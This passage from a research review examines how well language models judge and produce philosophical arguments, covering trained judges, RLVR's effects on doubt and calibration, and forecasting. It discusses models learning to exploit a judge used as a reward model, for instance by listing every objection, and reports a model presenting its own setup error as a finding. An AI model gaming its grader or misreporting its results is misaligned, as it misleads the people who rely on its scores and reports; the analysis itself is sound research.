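Part of this contrast may arise because Cooper and colleagues deliberately kept some model-written critiques that had fooled or divided earlier model judges, so the bad critiques in LMCA are probably better than most at fooling a judge. To check that the trained judge hadn't just learned to recognise the style of model-written text, the researchers had the critiques rewritten, and the improvement remained. In the version with longer training, it also remained after the critiques were translated into Mandarin. So the judge wasn't relying on particular words, but it may have relied on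 something besides the quality of the reasoning that rewriting doesn't remove, such as whether a critique raises generic objections.

This method is an alternative to transfer. The judge is trained on conceptual arguments and then grades others from the same collection, so nothing has to carry over from mathematics or vaccines. The experts' grades also teach it a standard for good arguments in philosophy, which checkable questions do not provide, but it learns whatever mistakes the experts share. Such a large improvement from so few examples suggests that the original model already had much of the necessary ability. If so, a developer might need only to bring it out, which would make transfer less important for judging.

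The researchers hope to use such judges as reward models to train another model to produce good conceptual arguments. They expect this model to look for weaknesses in the judge. A simple example shows the danger. Suppose the judge's score for an argument is its true quality plus an independent error with the same variance. If a model writes 100 arguments and keeps the one with the highest score, then on average half of that argument's apparent advantage over an ordinary one is real, and the other half is the judge's error.

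Training can make this worse because the model learns to write the kind of argument the judge overrates, rather than picking from a fixed set. With the untrained Qwen as the judge, it could learn to write the polished but worthless critiques that Qwen rated highly. The trained judge rejects those, but it hasn't been trained on tricks that no model has tried yet. Experts could grade the new arguments and retrain the judge, in a cycle like the one Davidson proposed for detecting manipulation. This would work only as long as the experts could still recognise bad arguments themselves.

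Listing many objections could be one such trick. LMCA's scale for strength generally doesn't penalise a critique for including nine bad arguments along with one that succeeds. The overall grade does, but a judge that missed a few of the errors would penalise the critique too little. A model could therefore learn to raise every objection it can, leaving the reader to find the good one, which is much of the work the model was supposed to do.

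### Moral dilemmas and research work

LMCA tests how well models judge arguments, but a model that does this well could still be bad at reasoning through a problem itself. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests how well models reason through moral problems. It contains 1,000 scenarios, each with a list of things that experts think good reasoning should include or avoid, such as identifying a relevant consideration or weighing a trade-off. A model can reach any of several defensible conclusions and still score well.

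On MoReBench, neither a model's size nor its scores on mathematics, code and science predicted how well it did. Cooper and colleagues found the opposite. The MoReBench result is evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't automatically bring skill in moral reasoning, but the findings could also differ because the two tests measure different skills. Mentioning the considerations on an expert's list takes breadth, while noticing that the wrong premise is under attack in Aunt Dahlia's case takes precision, which is closer to the skill needed in mathematics.

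Moral reasoning also includes skills that are fairly easy to check. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish measuring what a model values from measuring whether it can apply a moral principle. Applying a principle involves identifying what matters in a situation and reasoning step by step to a verdict. Practice in mathematics seems more likely to help with this than with a model's values, because people can agree on what follows from a principle without agreeing that the principle is right.

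Epoch AI has tested models on its own research work, where many decisions are matters of judgement but an employer must still decide whether the result is good enough. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October 2026 version gave six models 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and people graded the results against the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, too few for Epoch AI to accept the work from a person.

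The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The lack of an answer key doesn't explain this mistake, because anyone could have checked the cause. GPT-6 Astra didn't check whether its own setup might explain a surprising result. Scientists learn to do this through practice on checkable questions, and the habit would be just as useful in philosophy.

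*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a further round in November, which tested newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Models that do about equally well on benchmarks, most of which have answer keys, can therefore differ considerably at work that requires judgement. The models also tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a model used as a judge.

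These tasks are harder to check than benchmark questions, but they also take longer, involve more tools and depend on knowing what Epoch AI wants. A model could do badly because of any of those other differences, so the results are better evidence that benchmark scores overstate models' usefulness than that reasoning skill fails to transfer.

### The people behind the grades

LMCA remains the most direct test of whether a model can judge arguments on unverifiable questions. It depends heavily on Emery Cooper, who graded all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 version. The dataset contains only 2,140 ratings, so most critiques have no second grade.

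The comparison with other raters shows that her grades reflect more than personal opinion, but they are imperfect. On the 52 critiques that several people graded, her first grades differed from the group's final average by 0.12, and by 0.08 after she double-checked them. GPT-5's grades differed from that average by 0.17. A model that disagrees with a single unchecked grade will therefore sometimes be right. As models get closer to the experts, a larger share of their apparent errors will be errors in the grades.

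The other raters may share some of her errors, because they worked together on the project, discussed their disagreements and chose one another as colleagues. Philosophers from another tradition might have less patience with imaginary cases, or care less about whether a critique refutes every plausible reading of a text. If their grades ranked the models in the same order, the scores would be better evidence of good judgement, rather than just agreement with one group.

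The models may also have influenced the grades. Cooper checked the cases in which she disagreed most with the best model judges, and revised some of her ratings. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it finds only those that make the models look worse than they are, because there is no disagreement where Cooper and the models made the same mistake.

People can also defer to a model without realising it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with the help of an AI agent. For each of several decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, and more than half considered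 the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Cooper was in a better position than these specialists because she had graded each critique before consulting a model. She and her colleagues also felt that seeing the models' judgements helped little beyond the effect of checking a grade twice. But the specialists had misjudged their own independence, so a rater's impression offers little reassurance. The dataset keeps every original grade, so researchers could check more reliably by scoring the same models against both the original and revised grades. They could also have a second group of raters recheck their grades without seeing any model's opinion. If agreement with the models rose only among raters who had seen the models' opinions, the models would be influencing the grades used to evaluate them.

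## What training on checked answers does to doubt, calibration and range of ideas

Training on checked answers could also make a model worse at philosophy, an example of negative transfer. Inspecting Intelligence's *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, an essay from August 2026, proposes that the best model for philosophy may be a *checkpoint* (a copy saved partway through training) from before the heaviest RLVR. The author suspects that RLVR narrows the range of ideas a model can produce, teaches it to stop admitting uncertainty, and makes its prose worse. The prose probably matters least, since a dull essay can still contain sound reasoning. The author knows of no evaluation that compares checkpoints on philosophy, so the proposal remains a hypothesis, though researchers have tested parts of it.

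### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p on average, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than "I don't know". For example, a model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks use this scoring too, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

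A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only if

p > k / (1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Inspecting Intelligence cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But o1 was also trained to reason with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how often a model without that training would have made up answers.

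The incentive to guess applies directly only to the training questions, which all have answers. It harms philosophy only if the habit of guessing carries over to questions without answers.

### Questions that call for doubt

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a mix of ordinary questions and questions they should not answer outright. Some of these left out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. Others had a false premise, had no known answer or were subjective, such as moral dilemmas. A model *abstained* if it expressed doubt, added caveats or pointed out the problem instead of giving a definite answer.

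Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were made from. They did worse even on mathematics problems with missing information, although their training subjects included mathematics. Both learned by imitating written reasoning, so their results are only indirect evidence about RLVR.

The better evidence comes from Tulu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. For most kinds of question, abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then fell after RLVR. Inspecting Intelligence calls for this sort of comparison, though this one covers only one family of models and only their willingness to express doubt.

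Several findings suggest that the reasoning models may abstain less often because they are more inclined to answer, even though they can still tell which questions are faulty. The models often expressed uncertainty while thinking and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to say so. A prompt describing when to abstain also helped, without causing many needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

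The problem has persisted in newer models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, using prompts warning that information might be missing. All the models were worse at abstaining than the 83 people in a comparison study. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but continued reasoning anyway. A reward that discouraged this extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7% on average, though the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks.

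Abstention is an incomplete measure of ethical reasoning. A model that answered "it depends" to every moral dilemma would get full marks for abstaining, but a good philosopher would explain what the answer depends on and which considerations seem strongest.

### Fewer solutions or fewer ideas?

The evidence that RLVR narrows a model's range comes mainly from mathematics and code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR by letting each try a problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

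1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RLVR raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to 0. The trained model is far better on a single attempt, averaging 45% against the base model's 11%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only A.

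Yue and colleagues found this pattern in every family of models they tested. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers read solutions to the hardest problems in one set and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had answered correctly. The trained model's figure was 23 of 25.

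Other researchers dispute the conclusion that RLVR can't take a model beyond what its base version could do. According to Inspecting Intelligence, some groups report that longer and better-regulated reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can do so. The logic-puzzle experiment also suggests this, since RLVR raised the share of very hard mathematics problems that the model solved within 32 attempts. Yue and colleagues themselves leave open whether much more training would change their result.

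The dispute may also matter less than it seems. If a base model would find a proof once in ten million attempts, the proof is within its range only in theory, and training that makes the model likely to find it is useful. Models trained with RLVR are now making new discoveries in mathematics, so a narrower range doesn't seem to rule out original work.

The training also hasn't necessarily deleted the solutions a model no longer produces. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the practical question is whether anyone can still get those solutions out of it. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling as random as the base model's, the trained model solved slightly more problems with many attempts than it had before, but still fewer than the base model. Some of the variety was therefore only suppressed, and the rest was at least hard to recover this way.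 Inspecting Intelligence mentions another method, asking a model for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Nobody seems to have measured how much variety such methods recover in philosophy.

Philosophy also needs a measure of how varied the arguments are. The usual measures compare words and phrases, so they would give a high score to ten essays against eating meat that used very different language, even if all ten rested on the suffering of animals. They would give a lower score to ten essays that opened with the same sentence and then argued from different grounds, such as suffering, climate change and the character of the eater. Variety in wording and variety in argument are connected, because a model writes one word at a time and a familiar opening tends to lead to a familiar conclusion. But we can't tell from a drop in one how far the other has fallen.

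On the programming question, Qwen went from three strategies to one after RLVR. That is closer to a loss of ideas, though it is a single example with an answer key. To measure such a loss in philosophy, experts would have to sort a model's arguments by their main idea and count only the good ones, because part of any measured drop in variety comes from the model no longer producing nonsense.

Even if RLVR reduces the number of good ideas, an earlier checkpoint might not be better at philosophy. Philosophy also requires checking steps and keeping a long argument consistent, and Inspecting Intelligence credits RLVR with improving both. The essay suggests using one model to generate ideas and another to attack them. An earlier checkpoint may also show RLVR's influence, since developers often train models to imitate reasoning written by older models that had been through it. Preference training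 also reduces variety, so a checkpoint from just before RLVR would restore only part of it. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have kept rising, so any harm RLVR does to models' ability to judge arguments has been smaller than the gains from everything else. However, the index doesn't measure how many different ideas a model can produce.

### Rewarding honest confidence

If the reward discourages doubt, a developer can change it instead of going back to an earlier checkpoint. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate amount c for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above c.

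This can go badly wrong with standard training methods. A model that is still bad at a task earns more by declining than by trying. Once it has almost stopped trying, it has hardly any successes to learn from, and one small model ended up declining everything. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximising

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so the training always pushes the model to keep trying.

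Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On a hard competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

Some of this caution carried over to AbstentionBench, which includes questions on history, medicine and moral dilemmas. The model's average F1 for abstaining rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary assistant of the same size scored 0.59. But much of the gain could come from declining more often rather than from better judgement about when to decline. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the whole set. This comparison is rough because the published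 scores are averages over 20 datasets.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. The reward was

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is a form of the Brier score used for human forecasters. A model might seem able to exploit it by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting no confidence in them. But if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q = p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. A guess with a 10% chance earns 0.01 on average with honest confidence and −0.8 with complete confidence.

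Damani and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about sets of paragraphs. Some sets lacked the information needed to answer. The table shows averages over six other tests, in subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge. "Error in confidence" is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last column is the chance that the model is more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 50% is what random guessing would give.

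| Training | Accuracy | Error in confidence | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| RLVR | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Reward for honest confidence | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

RLVR reduced the calibration error from 53 points to 37 on the kind of question used in training, because the model's accuracy rose closer to its excessive confidence. It increased the error only on other subjects. The reward for honest confidence reduced the error on both. It also made the model better at telling which of its answers were right, so it did more than lower the model's confidence across the board. Results were similar after training on mathematics, where the error on other subjects was 49 points with RLVR and 25 with the new reward.

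This is good evidence that calibration transfers between subjects, but every test had an answer key, and an error of 21 points is still large. On unfamiliar tests, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. Checking for this inconsistency doesn't require an answer key, so researchers could do it in ethics too.

### Answers that arrive late

The same reward works for forecasts, which can be marked correct or incorrect once the outcome is known. Developers can therefore use short-range forecasts to train and test a model's judgement on politics and business, where it can't simply calculate the answer.

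AI forecasters have improved quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points per question behind. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, a statistical tie. The published p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% range from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 in the bots', so either side could have a modest real lead, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion using a different benchmark.

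These results don't show that training on forecasts caused the improvement, since the bots' makers could also use better general models, news searches and statistical corrections. But they do show how useful delayed answers are. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, and people could identify the ten bots worth relying on only by using resolved questions. Resolved questions also let people correct a model's confidence. If events the model gives a 90% chance happen only 75% of the time, people can treat its future 90% forecasts as 75%.

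Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that tournament questions are all short-term, which limits what the results can show. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is sound. It applies even more strongly to questions that never resolve. Suppose one model is 60% confident that it is good to create additional happy people, and another is 95% confident. No event will change either model's score. Someone could also apply the correction from 90% to 75% to these moral claims, but nobody could check whether it was too large, too small or in the wrong direction.
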